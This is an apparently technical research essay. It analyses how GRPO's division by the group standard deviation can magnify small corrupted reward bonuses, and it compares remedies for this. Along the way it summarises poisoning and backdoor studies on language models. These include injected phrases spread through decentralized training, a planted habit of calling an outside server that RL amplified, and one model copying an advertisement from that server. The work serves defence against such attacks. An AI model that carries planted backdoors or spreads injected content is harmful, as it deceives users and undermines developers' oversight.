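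Their formula for the advantage includes the division by σ, but they report no run without it, so its share of the effect is unknown. That share may have been small, because the poisoned reward models gave the target concept a large bonus. When the concept was blood, the ImageReward model scored pictures with it 0.379 higher on average, after a sigmoid mapped the scores to between 0 and 1. A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a pair with that difference must be at least 0.379 × 4 ≈ 1.5 apart in raw score.

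If one picture in an otherwise tied group of four gets a bonus of 1.5, σ is 0.65, and dividing by it widens the gap from 1.5 to 2.31, a factor of about 1.5. For the bonus of 0.01 in the earlier group of eight, the factor was 302. Pictures sampled during training may show the concept less clearly than the test pairs did, which would make the bonus smaller and the factor larger. Still, BadReward mainly shows that GRPO can transmit a large corrupted preference, and it doesn't test whether division makes a tiny one dangerous.

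### Attacks that leave the reward accurate

An attacker can poison training without corrupting any scores by pairing a harmful passage with a correct answer. The verifier checks only the answer, so it scores the response as designed. Since all the tokens in a response share one advantage, training reinforces the harmful passage along with the answer.

Blagoev and colleagues demonstrated this in decentralized GRPO, where several computers contribute responses to a shared pool and each trains its own copy of the model on them. One of the four participants was malicious and submitted correct answers with unwanted content added. Within about 40 updates, the honest participants' 1.5-billion-parameter models were producing a planted phrase in almost all their responses. In another test, they learned to write that 2 and 2 make 5, with a success rate of around 90%. These results are averages over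 five random seeds. The attacker supplies responses that already contain the planted text, so the honest models don't have to produce it first.

The researchers also calculated how the strength of the attack depends on the share $p$ of poisoned responses in a group. If these score 1 and all the others score 0, their advantages add up, per response in the group, to

$$p\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

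As with any selective bonus, the attack is strongest when half the responses are carriers. Without dividing by the standard deviation, its strength would be $p(1-p)$, which peaks at the same share but falls off faster. At a share of 10%, the attack keeps 60% of its maximum strength with the division and 36% without it, so the division moderately helps an attacker who controls few responses. If the honest responses are all correct too, every advantage is zero and the planted phrase gains nothing. Blagoev and colleagues see a similar pattern in their results, since most of the attacks took longer to succeed on a better, 3-billion-parameter model.

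In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 before reinforcement learning. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model, often to appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. The behavior here was a rare tendency to send questions to an outside server, which returned correct answers. The researchers then trained both models with GRPO on clean data and unaltered rewards. The models used the server in 0–0.2% of responses before this training and in 40–98% afterward. On questions from other datasets, the rate after training was 13–30%.

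The server's replies could also carry unrelated content, such as a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer. Qwen3-8B copied the recommendation into its responses, where it earned no reward itself but received the same advantage as the correct answer. On 103 new questions about printers, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement.

Lai and colleagues attribute the growth to GRPO's within-group comparison, because responses that used the server had higher advantages before server use spread. They date this gap to around update 80. But they also report that the model made no calls to the server during the first 144 updates, which would leave no advantages to average for responses that used it. Either rounding or smoothing hid a few early calls, or the two figures describe different runs.

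A second model that started with a weaker version of the habit did not develop it further in 600 updates of the same training. This again suggests that the behavior must appear often enough to be reinforced. The researchers argue that any reinforcement learning method would amplify a habit that earns more reward, which is reasonable, but they tested only GRPO and didn't vary the divisor.

### Did anyone test the contrast within groups?

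*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing deliberately corrupted rewards in GRPO. The experiment left the verifier unchanged and added 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the training data, designed so that responses that complied with a harmful request also tended to earn the reward. Training used standard GRPO with eight responses per prompt. In the runs on mathematics data, the success rate of harmful requests containing the trigger rose from 9.0–24.6% to 64.3–75.7% across five models. Performance on mathematics was about the same as after clean training.

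Guo and colleagues chose prompts on which other models' responses varied most between success and failure. Without this selection, the average success rate on three benchmarks fell from 65.2% to 48.0%, a relative drop of about 26%, although the paper gives 31%. They conclude that some spread in the rewards is essential for learning the trigger.

This supports the importance of contrast within a group but gives little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. When all rewards in a group are identical, every response gets zero advantage with or without the division, so prompts that produce mixed results would help the attacker either way. The selection also took place before training, used different models, and measured a combination of right answers and harmful content instead of the training reward alone. With right-or-wrong scores in groups of eight, the division can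 make little difference.

Guo and colleagues also tracked the spread of rewards on the poisoned prompts during training. The spread shrank as harmful responses became more common, as expected if more of the responses to each prompt earned the reward. They didn't compare this with a run that used mean-only normalization. They found that a poisoned reward model had much less effect than their attack, but they used PPO for that version, so the comparison changes both the algorithm and the source of the reward.

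Comparing studies that use different normalization can't fill the gap. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, subtracted the group mean without dividing by σ. But it planted the backdoor in an earlier stage and used GRPO mainly to restore the agent's ordinary coding ability. Any difference between its results and those of Guo and colleagues could come from the task, the model or the attack.

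### The missing experiment

A direct test would train one language model with one poisoned reward model, at several bonus sizes, with and without the division. The target could be a harmless word, so the researchers wouldn't have to create a dangerous model. They would need a second reward model trained on the same data without the poison. Mixing the two models' scores would then set the size of the bonus:

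$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{poisoned}} - r_{\text{clean}})$$

The reward is clean when λ = 0, and raising λ increases the bonus without changing which feature triggers it. The researchers should measure the actual bonus on pairs of responses that differ only in the target word, because the scores of two separately trained reward models will also differ for other reasons.

The comparison of chat models in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* would be a good starting point if the mean-only advantages were also multiplied by a fixed constant, so that the average update on clean rewards is as large as in standard GRPO. The original comparison did not include this adjustment.

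Both rules also need a run with clean rewards, because removing the division can change what a model learns even without an attack. *GDPO* (2026), the paper on the method that Leng and colleagues started from, reports averages over five runs for a model trained to call software tools. Removing the division hardly changed average accuracy (29.26% instead of 30.18%), but the share of correctly formatted outputs was 0% instead of 76.33%. If a model failed to learn a poisoned habit under those conditions, it might be failing to learn small secondary rewards of any kind. Experiments should therefore compare how much the poison increases use of the word with the division and without it.

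The earlier formulas predict what the results should look like. Suppose the clean rewards in a group are tied, half the responses contain the word, and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a large group, the average gap in advantage between responses with and without the word is about

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{0.05^2 + \delta^2/4}}$$

with the division. For the other rule, take a constant of 2, which gives the same advantages as standard GRPO in a group with a σ of 0.5. The gap is then 2δ.

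| Bonus δ | Gap with division | Gap without division, times 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 1.79 | 0.40 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1 |

If magnification matters in practice, a small bonus for a word should make that word spread much faster when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation than when it doesn't, and this difference should shrink toward zero as the bonus grows. An experiment with only a large bonus, like the one in BadReward, could therefore miss the effect. When a prompt's clean rewards differ widely, the division should make little difference even for a small bonus, so researchers should test both these prompts and prompts whose clean rewards are close together.

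The word must be common enough at the start of training to appear in many groups. If 10% of responses contain it, about 57% of groups of eight will have at least one response with the word. Groups of two or four would be a poor choice because their advantages have a much narrower range of possible values. Testing five bonus sizes, including zero, with two rules and five random seeds would require 50 training runs for each set of prompts, which is feasible with a model of one or two billion parameters.

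The researchers should mainly measure how often the word appears in responses to new prompts after each block of updates, since it could spread at very different speeds and still reach a similar final share. They should also save each group's clean scores, σ and share of carriers. These records would show whether the word spread through near-tied groups, as expected under the magnification account, or mostly through groups where it happened to appear in better answers.

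## When does cancellation dominate, and when does magnification?

Whether dividing by σ magnifies a small selective bonus depends on how large the corrupted differences in a group are compared with the real differences in quality. The formulas below are derived from the additive model of a corrupted score without the noise term, $r = c + b + \delta t$, and are not measured results.

### How strongly a group favors a feature

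Suppose that a share $q$ of the responses in a group are carriers, and that carriers are as good on average as the other responses. The offset $b$ disappears with the mean, and the two kinds of variance add up:

$$\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \delta^2 q(1-q)$$

A carrier's advantage is then $\delta(1-q)/\sigma$ on average. Adding up the carriers' advantages and dividing by the group size gives the average push toward the feature:

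$$P = \frac{\delta\,q(1-q)}{\sigma}$$

The bonus's contribution to the update is exactly $P$ times the difference between the average gradients of responses with and without the feature. With right-or-wrong clean rewards, the corresponding coefficient for right versus wrong answers is $p(1-p)/\sigma$, where $p$ is the share of right answers. Without a bonus, this coefficient equals $\sigma$, as in Bay and Yearick's formula.

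The push toward the feature has two limits. In a tied group, $\operatorname{Var}(c)$ is zero and

$$P = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

for any positive bonus. In a group with large real differences, the bonus hardly affects σ, and

$$P \approx \frac{\delta\,q(1-q)}{\operatorname{sd}(c)}$$

where $\operatorname{sd}(c)$ is the standard deviation of the clean rewards.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result for rewards with several components. If the components are uncorrelated, each component's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the total reward's standard deviation. For a selective bonus, this correlation is $\delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}/\sigma$, and multiplying it by $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ gives $P$.

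### The crossover

The bonus and the real differences contribute equally to the variance when

$$\delta\sqrt{q(1-q)} = \operatorname{sd}(c)$$

At this point the push is 71% of its maximum. Below it, the push grows roughly in proportion to the bonus, and well above it, a larger bonus barely increases the push. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* gives a similar condition for groups in which every attempt fails, with the penalty for invalid actions taking the place of the clean rewards.

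The table shows the transition for a bonus of 0.05 given to a quarter of the responses. The crossover is in the third row.

| Standard deviation of clean rewards | σ | Push with division | Push without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 0.433 | 0.009 |
| 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.393 | 0.009 |
| 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.306 | 0.009 |
| 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.172 | 0.009 |
| 0.165 | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.009 |
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.019 | 0.009 |

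The middle of this table doesn't apply to a verifier's clean scores. In a group of eight, their standard deviation is either zero or at least 0.33, so in a mixed group, a bonus given to a quarter of the responses would have to be at least about 0.76 to reach the crossover. A small shaping term is therefore either fully magnified or nearly harmless. A reward model's scores can have any spread. Li and colleagues found a typical within-group standard deviation of 0.165. If all of that spread reflected real quality, the crossover would be at a bonus of about 0.38.

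Past the crossover, a larger bonus mainly weakens the useful signal. In an evenly split group with one right and one wrong carrier, the push toward right answers is 0.50 without a bonus, 0.38 with a bonus of 1, and 0.06 with a bonus of 10. As the bonus grows from 1 to 10, the push toward the feature rises only from 0.28 to 0.43. A single extreme score, which is the case of one carrier with an enormous $\delta$, has the same effect.

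### A batch of 32 prompts

Both pushes are divided by the same number, so their ratio within a single group is $\delta q(1-q)$ to $p(1-p)$ under every rule. The division can change their ratio only across a whole batch.

Consider 32 prompts with eight responses each. Two responses in every group carry a bonus of 0.05. The clean rewards are tied in 20 groups. The other 12 have four right and four wrong answers, with one carrier on each side. Adding up the pushes over the batch gives:

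| Rule | Toward carriers, tied groups | Toward carriers, split groups | Toward carriers, total | Toward right answers | Carriers ÷ right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 8.7 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean-only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Batch-level (centered scores) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 0.1 |

Standard GRPO promotes the corrupted feature about one and a half times as strongly as it promotes right answers, even though the reward for a right answer is 20 times the reward for the feature. The other two rules promote the feature a tenth as strongly as they promote right answers.

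*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* proves that dividing by a group's own σ gives every group with any spread the same influence, measured by the sum of its squared advantages. Batch-level scaling instead gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the variance. In this batch, the tied groups therefore have 62.5% of the influence under standard GRPO and 0.3% under batch-level scaling.

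A smaller bonus hardly helps under standard GRPO. Cutting it from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers the ratio only from 1.48 to 1.45. If we subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, the same cut lowers the ratio from 0.10 to 0.02. With a bonus of 1, as large as the reward for a right answer, the ratio is 2.7 under standard GRPO and 2.0 without the division, so leaving out the division no longer gives much protection.

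The number of tied groups matters more. Standard GRPO reinforces the feature more strongly than correctness once 17 of the 32 groups are tied, whereas mean-only normalization does so only once 31 are tied.

Random noise narrows the gap between standard GRPO and the mean-only version. If every score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ratio under standard GRPO drops from 1.5 to about 0.6, which is still about six times the mean-only ratio.

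Ichihara and colleagues saw one reward overwhelm another in real training, though without an attack. They trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability, and the readability scores varied more. With standard GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped using Japanese characters, because the readability measure mainly rewarded avoiding difficult Japanese words.

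Mean-only normalization helped somewhat, with scores of 0.77 for readability and 0.63 for accuracy. An AI judge not used in training preferred the mean-only model's translations to the untrained model's 42.6% of the time, compared with 35.6% for standard GRPO. Mean-only normalization did better than standard GRPO on this measure in four of five combinations of model and target language. The partial improvement fits the algebra, since leaving out the division can't change the balance between two rewards within the same group.

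### The regimes side by side

The numbers in this table use the bonus of 0.05 and two carriers in eight from the batch above.

| Situation | Standard GRPO | Mean-only |
|---|---|---|
| Shared offset | No effect | No effect |
| All of a prompt's scores multiplied by a positive factor | No effect | The prompt's weight changes by that factor |
| Selective bonus, mixed group | Push of about δq(1−q)/sd(c), here 0.02 | Push of δq(1−q), here 0.01 |
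| Selective bonus, tied group | Push of √(q(1−q)) for any bonus, here 0.43 | Push of δq(1−q), here 0.01 |
| No carriers in the group | No effect | No effect |
| Only carriers in the group | No effect | No effect |
| One extreme score | Its advantage can't exceed √(G−1), but contrasts among the others nearly vanish | Its advantage has no limit, but contrasts among the others survive |
| Random noise, mixed group | Small next to real differences | Small next to real differences |
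| Random noise, tied group | Advantages of typical size 1 in random directions | Advantages as small as the noise |

Random noise favors no particular feature, so it doesn't push the policy in a consistent direction. It does harm by giving some responses an advantage with the wrong sign. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how often this happens when the noise is independent and normally distributed. Subtracting the group mean removes only the noise's average across the group. In a group of eight where the noise has the same standard deviation as the true rewards, a response whose true reward is one standard deviation from the mean gets the wrong sign about 14% of the time. This rises to about 40% for a response a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean.

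### Task difficulty and saturation

With a verifier, the share of tied groups depends on how often the model solves each problem. If it succeeds with probability $p$, a group's answers are all correct or all incorrect with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to published solve rates for 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a mathematics dataset, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be tied. That is about 14 groups in the batch of 32 groups. If the other 18 were evenly split, the push toward the feature would be about 0.7 times the push toward correct answers. The true ratio would be higher because mixed groups are often lopsided, which weakens the push toward correct answers.

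The next table assumes that the model has the same success rate $p$ on every problem in the batch and that the two carriers in each group of eight are chosen at random. The values are the same for $p$ and $1-p$.

| Success rate | Tied groups | Carriers ÷ right answers, standard GRPO | Carriers ÷ right answers, mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 80% or 20% | 17% | 0.27 | 0.07 |
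| 90% or 10% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 95% or 5% | 66% | 2.5 | 0.23 |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 16 | 1.1 |

A run can therefore magnify corrupted rewards during two periods, first while the problems are still too hard and again after the model has mastered them. Between those periods, real reward differences dominate. The last row also shows the limits of mean-only normalization. When nearly every group is tied, few real differences remain to outweigh even an unmagnified bonus.

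*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical training guide, warns that the range of prompts with mixed results shrinks as a model improves. It recommends logging, from the first update, the share of groups with zero variance. If the reward is corrupted, that log has to use clean outcomes, as Yu's outcome filter does, because even a tiny bonus gives a tied group nonzero variance.

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes saturation under accurate right-or-wrong rewards. As accuracy rises, most advantages shrink toward zero, while the few remaining failures get increasingly large negative advantages. With a selective bonus, the growing number of groups in which every answer is right would also produce large advantages.

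The same magnification can carry a useful signal, depending on what the tie-breaking score rewards. *Save Your Saturated Data* trained models only on problems they had solved in eight out of eight attempts, and added a reward model's score to the verifier's mark. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 28.93 with ordinary GRPO to 29.62 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 38.74 to 40.24 for a 4-billion-parameter model. But adding a score for the diversity of the reasoning lowered the averages to 27.97 and 35.11.

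Random verifier errors also break ties. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, a single false positive reduces the 0.05 bonus's push from 0.43 to about 0.03, though the false positive is itself harmful.

Yu measured this effect on ties by flipping marks at random in runs with the length penalty and the outcome filter. With accurate marks, the filter kept 22% of groups at the last update. It kept 50% when 5% of marks were flipped and 69% when 15% were flipped. Final accuracy stayed near 75%, although each noisy setting had only one run.

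### Group size and rare features

Larger groups are tied less often. At a success rate of 95%, about 66% of groups of eight are tied, compared with 4% of groups of 64. With a quarter of responses as carriers and a bonus of 0.05, increasing the group size from eight to 64 lowers the ratio between the two pushes under standard GRPO from 2.5 to about 0.3. Mean-only normalization gives a ratio of 0.2 with groups of 64, so the choice between the two rules matters much less at that size. Larger groups don't help with problems the model never solves, because those groups are tied at any size.

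A larger group is also more likely to contain a rare feature. A feature found in 1% of responses appears in 47% of groups of 64, compared with about 8% of groups of 8.

Bay and Yearick's results for rare successes also apply to rare carriers in tied groups, with $q$ in place of $p$. On average, a feature found in 5% of responses gets 54% as much push in groups of eight as in very large groups. Raising that share to 95% would take 69 responses per group.

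*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* describes a bias in the advantages of right answers to hard prompts. In small groups, the same bias makes the advantage of a response with a rare corrupted feature too low. If 1% of responses have the feature, the advantage of a response with it would approach 9.95 in very large groups but can't exceed 2.65 in a group of eight.

This protection weakens as the feature spreads. In tied groups of eight, the average push is about 0.026 when 1% of responses have the feature and 0.46 when half do, so a magnified feature would spread slowly at first and then much faster.

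### When the feature goes with right or wrong answers

Carriers are often better or worse than other responses even without the bonus. Let $\operatorname{Cov}(c,t)$ be the covariance between the clean reward and having the feature. The full push on the feature, including what it gains or loses through correctness, is then

$$P_{\text{total}} = \frac{\delta\,q(1-q) + \operatorname{Cov}(c,t)}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \delta^2 q(1-q) + 2\delta\operatorname{Cov}(c,t)$$

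*CorrGRPO* (2026), which studies training with several rewards, focuses on the divisor, σ. A positive correlation between rewards increases σ and shrinks the advantages, and a negative one does the opposite. For a small bonus, the covariance in the numerator matters far more than the divisor. In a group split evenly between right and wrong answers, where two responses carry a bonus of 0.05, the total push is 0.26 if both of those responses are right, 0.02 if one is, and −0.24 if neither is.

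The two rules can therefore change the feature's frequency in opposite directions. Suppose that in the batch of 32 prompts, both carriers are wrong in each of the 12 split groups, so those groups discourage the feature. Under standard GRPO, the 20 tied groups outweigh them, and the total push toward the feature is 5.8. Under mean-only normalization, the total is −1.2, so the feature becomes less common.

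The correlation can also help the attacker. If both carriers are right in every split group, the feature gains from correctness under either rule, and the totals are 11.8 and 1.8. Most of the mean-only total would exist without any corruption, so a feature's spread during training doesn't by itself show that the reward favors it.

### What real training adds

Adding up pushes across prompts treats every prompt's gradient as having the same length and direction. In a language model, all prompts share the same parameters, and writing a particular word probably requires similar changes to them on many prompts, so those updates reinforce each other. Solving different problems may require changes that partly cancel. If so, the ratio of 1.5 would understate how fast the word spreads. A feature that takes different forms on different prompts would spread more slowly than the word.

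Bay and Yearick's training simulation leaves out this complication. It used 6,000 simulated prompts, each described by a probability of success, and their formula predicted the share of tied groups almost perfectly. Gao and colleagues ran their test on a real model, with a bonus for diverse answers instead of a corrupted reward. They calculated that dividing by σ would shift the final answer probabilities by up to 0.19, with no steady trend as group size increased. The 9-billion-parameter models they trained ended within 0.01 of the calculated values for groups of four and eight. Calculations from group statistics can therefore be accurate in a simple setting, but this experiment didn't test how a small bonus spreads across many different prompts.

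The push formula describes the first update on newly sampled responses. Clipping can matter when training reuses those responses for several updates. A run by Li and colleagues, for example, used GSPO with eight updates per round and kept the ratio of new to old probability between 0.9997 and 1.0004. Large advantages reach such limits sooner than small ones, so clipping should reduce the difference between magnified and unmagnified bonuses.

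A KL penalty can stop the small mean-only push after the model has moved only slightly, but Vojnovic and Yun's analysis implies that a magnified push can overcome the same penalty.

A small push can also add up over a long run. In an idealized model with one parameter, large groups, no KL penalty and a bonus of 0.05, standard GRPO would need about 25 times as many updates on evenly split prompts as on tied ones to raise a feature from 10% of responses to 90%. Mean-only normalization at the same learning rate would need, on either kind of prompt, about 50 times as many updates as standard GRPO needs on tied ones. Real differences in quality slow the spread of an unrelated feature but don't reverse it.

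Slow accumulation may have contributed to the collapse in Lee and colleagues' length-reward runs, but the timing doesn't show that the small length term on wrong answers was the cause. After 800 updates, accuracy was 65.4% with a weight of 0.01 on that term and 67.8% in one of the two runs without it.

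## Which changes reduce the magnification, and what do they cost?

The magnification comes from dividing by each group's own standard deviation, σ, so the simplest remedy is to skip that division. Other remedies limit the division or change the scores before it. Almost all of these remedies use only the scores, and it's impossible to tell from the scores whether a small difference is corrupted or real, so when they shrink corrupted differences they also shrink useful ones of the same size.

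### Leaving out the division

Mean-only normalization prevented the collapses caused by the length penalty and the prediction reward. A method with batch-level scaling also avoided collapse with the prediction reward. Neither rule removes the corrupted preference, and even a small push toward it in each update can add up over a long run.

Both rules also remove the protection against prompt-wide rescaling. Suppose a batch has 32 evenly split groups and a corrupted reward model multiplies one group's scores by ten. That group accounts for 3% of the batch's total absolute advantage under standard GRPO, but 24% under either of the other rules.

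Removing the division can also weaken small rewards that the developer wants. In the tool-calling experiment from *GDPO*, the model trained without the division never learned the required format. Because the division can't change the balance between format and correctness inside a group, the model probably learned the format under standard GRPO from groups whose correctness scores were nearly tied. In those groups, the division magnified differences in format, the same effect that makes a corrupted bonus dangerous.

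### Does the division speed up learning?

The main theoretical argument for keeping the division is about curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. On a sharply curved objective a long step overshoots, so a standard choice is a step inversely proportional to the curvature. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* proves that, near the current parameters, the model's success rate $J_i$ on prompt $i$ satisfies

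$$\|\nabla^2 J_i\| \le \tfrac{5}{2}X^2\sigma_i$$

where $X$ limits the size of the features the model uses. If the model nearly always gets a prompt right or wrong, σ is small, the success rate changes smoothly, and training can safely take a longer step. Dividing by σ does this automatically.

The resulting convergence bound is the mean-only bound multiplied by 2.5 times the average σ over prompts and updates, so dividing by σ gives the better guarantee when the average σ is below 0.4. In the runs where the researchers measured this multiplier, it ended between 0.28 and 0.47. The proof assumes one right answer per question, exact gradients, and prompts whose gradients don't interfere with each other. The last assumption held fairly well early in training but less well later.

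The same paper compared the three rules with three random seeds each. The first three columns give final accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The last column gives a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the problems it was trained on.

| Rule | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% | 85.9% |
| Batch-level | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% | 85.4% |
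| Mean-only | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% | 86.1% |

For the smaller model, the researchers used the learning rate that worked best for mean-only normalization in all three cases, so a poor step size doesn't explain mean-only normalization's lower scores. The larger model solved 68% of its training problems at the start, and the rest were few and similar, so dividing by the standard deviation had little to adjust. In a single run on harder problems, dividing by the standard deviation scored about 6 points higher than mean-only normalization on a held-out test.

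Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found no such benefit. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 48 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt, and all three rules performed about the same. They chose batch-level scaling for their final recipe, ScaleRL, because it was marginally better. ScaleRL computes σ_batch after subtracting the group means, so shared offsets still cancel. In a 16,000 GPU-hour run of the full recipe, dividing by each group's σ instead hardly changed the performance ceiling.

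Both studies used right-or-wrong rewards. With these rewards, σ in a group of 16 is either zero or between 0.24 and 0.5, so neither study tested division by a σ just above zero, which does the most harm.

The curvature argument also applies to a corrupted reward. In a tied group, the expected reward is $c + \delta q$, and both its gradient and its curvature shrink in proportion to δ. By this argument, the step should get longer as the bonus gets smaller, but faster convergence helps only if the reward measures the right thing.

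A different theoretical result, from *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), favors batch-level scaling. The paper examines when each PPO-style update is guaranteed not to lower the expected reward. For single-turn tasks, with the whole response treated as one action, subtracting the group mean and scaling at the batch level both preserve this guarantee, but dividing by each group's spread breaks it. This doesn't contradict the curvature result, which concerns how fast plain gradient ascent converges.

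*TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models to reason briefly was more stable with batch-level scaling than with standard scaling. With 16 responses per group, the largest advantage was 3.75 with standard scaling and 1.88 with batch-level scaling. A lone right answer gets an advantage of exactly 3.75 under standard scaling when the software computes σ with $G-1$. The standard-scaling run had a sharp drop near update 280, and its accuracy on a competition test fell below 5% partway through, while the batch-level run stayed above 10%. Both accuracies are far below the 71.1% that the finished 1.5-billion-parameter model reached, so they are better evidence about stability than about final quality.

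*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* also proposes a compromise called IS-GRPO. It draws prompts with a probability proportional to σ and then divides by σ as usual. On average the two factors cancel:

$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}\cdot\frac{\nabla J_i}{2\sigma_i} \;\propto\; \sum_i \nabla J_i$$

The average update thus has the same direction as with mean-only normalization, so a tied prompt with a tiny bonus should have little effect over many batches. In practice, the software estimates each prompt's σ from the share of right answers. The estimate starts at 0.5, the highest possible value, and moves a tenth of the way toward the new value each time the prompt is drawn. Until the estimate has fallen, training keeps drawing the tied prompt and applying the full magnified update. On the 7-billion-parameter model, IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, one point more than mean-only normalization, with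 a variation of 0.6 points between seeds. Nobody has tested IS-GRPO with corrupted rewards.

### Accurate rewards that the division distorts

The division can also mistrain a model when every reward is accurate. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for models that forecast events. The reward is the negative Brier score, which penalizes the squared error of the stated probabilities, and all responses in a group are scored against the same outcome.

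Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and two responses forecast 79% and 81%. The higher forecast scores 0.016 better if the event happens and 0.064 worse if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these differences cancel (0.8 × 0.016 = 0.2 × 0.064), so mean-only normalization leaves the forecast at 80% on average. Dividing by σ makes the advantage gap 2 in both cases. The higher forecast then has the larger advantage 80% of the time, so training pushes the forecast upward.

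For large groups, Ye and colleagues derive that the division in effect replaces the true probability $p_k$ of outcome $k$ with

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k/(\sigma_k+\varepsilon)}{\sum_j p_j/(\sigma_j+\varepsilon)}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the scores if outcome $k$ occurs. For forecasts clustered around 80%, the target is about 94%, and it moves further up as the forecasts do. Bereket and Leskovec had earlier shown this overconfidence for events with two outcomes. With more outcomes, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability from one outcome to another.

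In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division worsened the Brier score but left the accuracy of the most likely outcome largely unchanged, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the harm. They trained their main model, based on GLM-4.5-Air, without the division. Its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another, but they credit those gains to training on several forecast dates per event.

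### A floor under σ

A developer can keep the division but stop σ from getting too small:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\max(\sigma,\ \sigma_{\min})}$$

Putting a floor $\sigma_{\min}$ on the standard deviation keeps the division from magnifying any difference by more than $1/\sigma_{\min}$. With a floor of 0.3, a response that scores 0.71 when the seven others score 0.70 gets an advantage of 0.03 instead of 2.65.

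Choosing the floor is easy when the main reward comes from a right-or-wrong verifier. The smallest nonzero σ that the verifier's rewards can produce is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, which is 0.33 for groups of eight, 0.24 for 16 and 0.12 for 64. A floor just below that value does not affect groups with both right and wrong answers, and it limits the magnification of small shaping terms in groups where the verifier scores every answer the same. Every benefit that *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* measured came from groups of eight with a σ of at least 0.33, so a floor of 0.3 would not have changed those runs.

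A reward model's scores have no such gap. If σ is below 0.3 in most groups, a floor of 0.3 makes the rule close to mean-only normalization. A floor of 0.1 would affect fewer groups but still allow tenfold magnification. A sensible floor would be well above the reward model's noise, which developers can estimate from several scores for the same response or from several comparable reward models.

The floor is measured in the same units as the reward, so a developer has to set it again after switching to a reward model with a different range. For the same reason, a corruption that scales up all of a prompt's scores can raise the spread of a near-tied group above the floor.

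Skipping near-tied groups removes the bonus's effect entirely when the standard deviation of the group's rewards is below the threshold, whereas a floor leaves a push proportional to the bonus. Neither remedy helps above the threshold. If half the responses get the bonus, any bonus over 0.1 gets the full magnified push with a threshold of 0.05. With a threshold of 0.3, the bonus would have to exceed 0.6.

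Skipping a group loses whatever the model could have learned from it. Early in Bian and colleagues' training, every response failed in more than half of the groups. If the right-or-wrong rewards are accurate, dropping such groups loses nothing. Khatri and colleagues even reached a higher performance ceiling when they left groups with identical rewards out of the average.

A filter that drops only groups with exactly tied rewards will keep a group where a tiny bonus breaks the tie. A filter that also drops near-ties discards useful small differences. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, for example, the gains came from a reward model's score in groups where every answer was right. A filter on clean outcomes, like Yu's, needs no threshold, but it does need a verifier that the corruption hasn't affected. A chat model trained only on a reward model doesn't have one.

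### Bounded scores

Li and colleagues designed their method, RoVR-GSPO, for extreme scores. It replaces the group mean with a robust center $\hat\theta$ that a few outliers can hardly move, and then bounds each response's distance $u$ from that center:

$$\chi_\kappa(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}}, \qquad A_i = \frac{\chi_\kappa(r_i-\hat\theta)}{\sqrt{s_{\min}^2 + \frac{1}{G}\sum_j \chi_\kappa(r_j-\hat\theta)^2}}$$

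Small distances stay almost the same, while very large ones can't exceed κ. The outlier therefore can't inflate the divisor without limit.

In the earlier group with scores of 10, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the response that scored 10 is a wrong answer. With κ = 2, no floor, and the median in place of the robust center, the advantages are 2.22 for this outlier, 0 for the right answers and about −1.0 for the other wrong ones. The contrast between the right answers and the other wrong ones is 1.0, compared with 0.32 under standard GRPO and 2 before the corruption. Training still reinforces the outlier because it gets the largest advantage.

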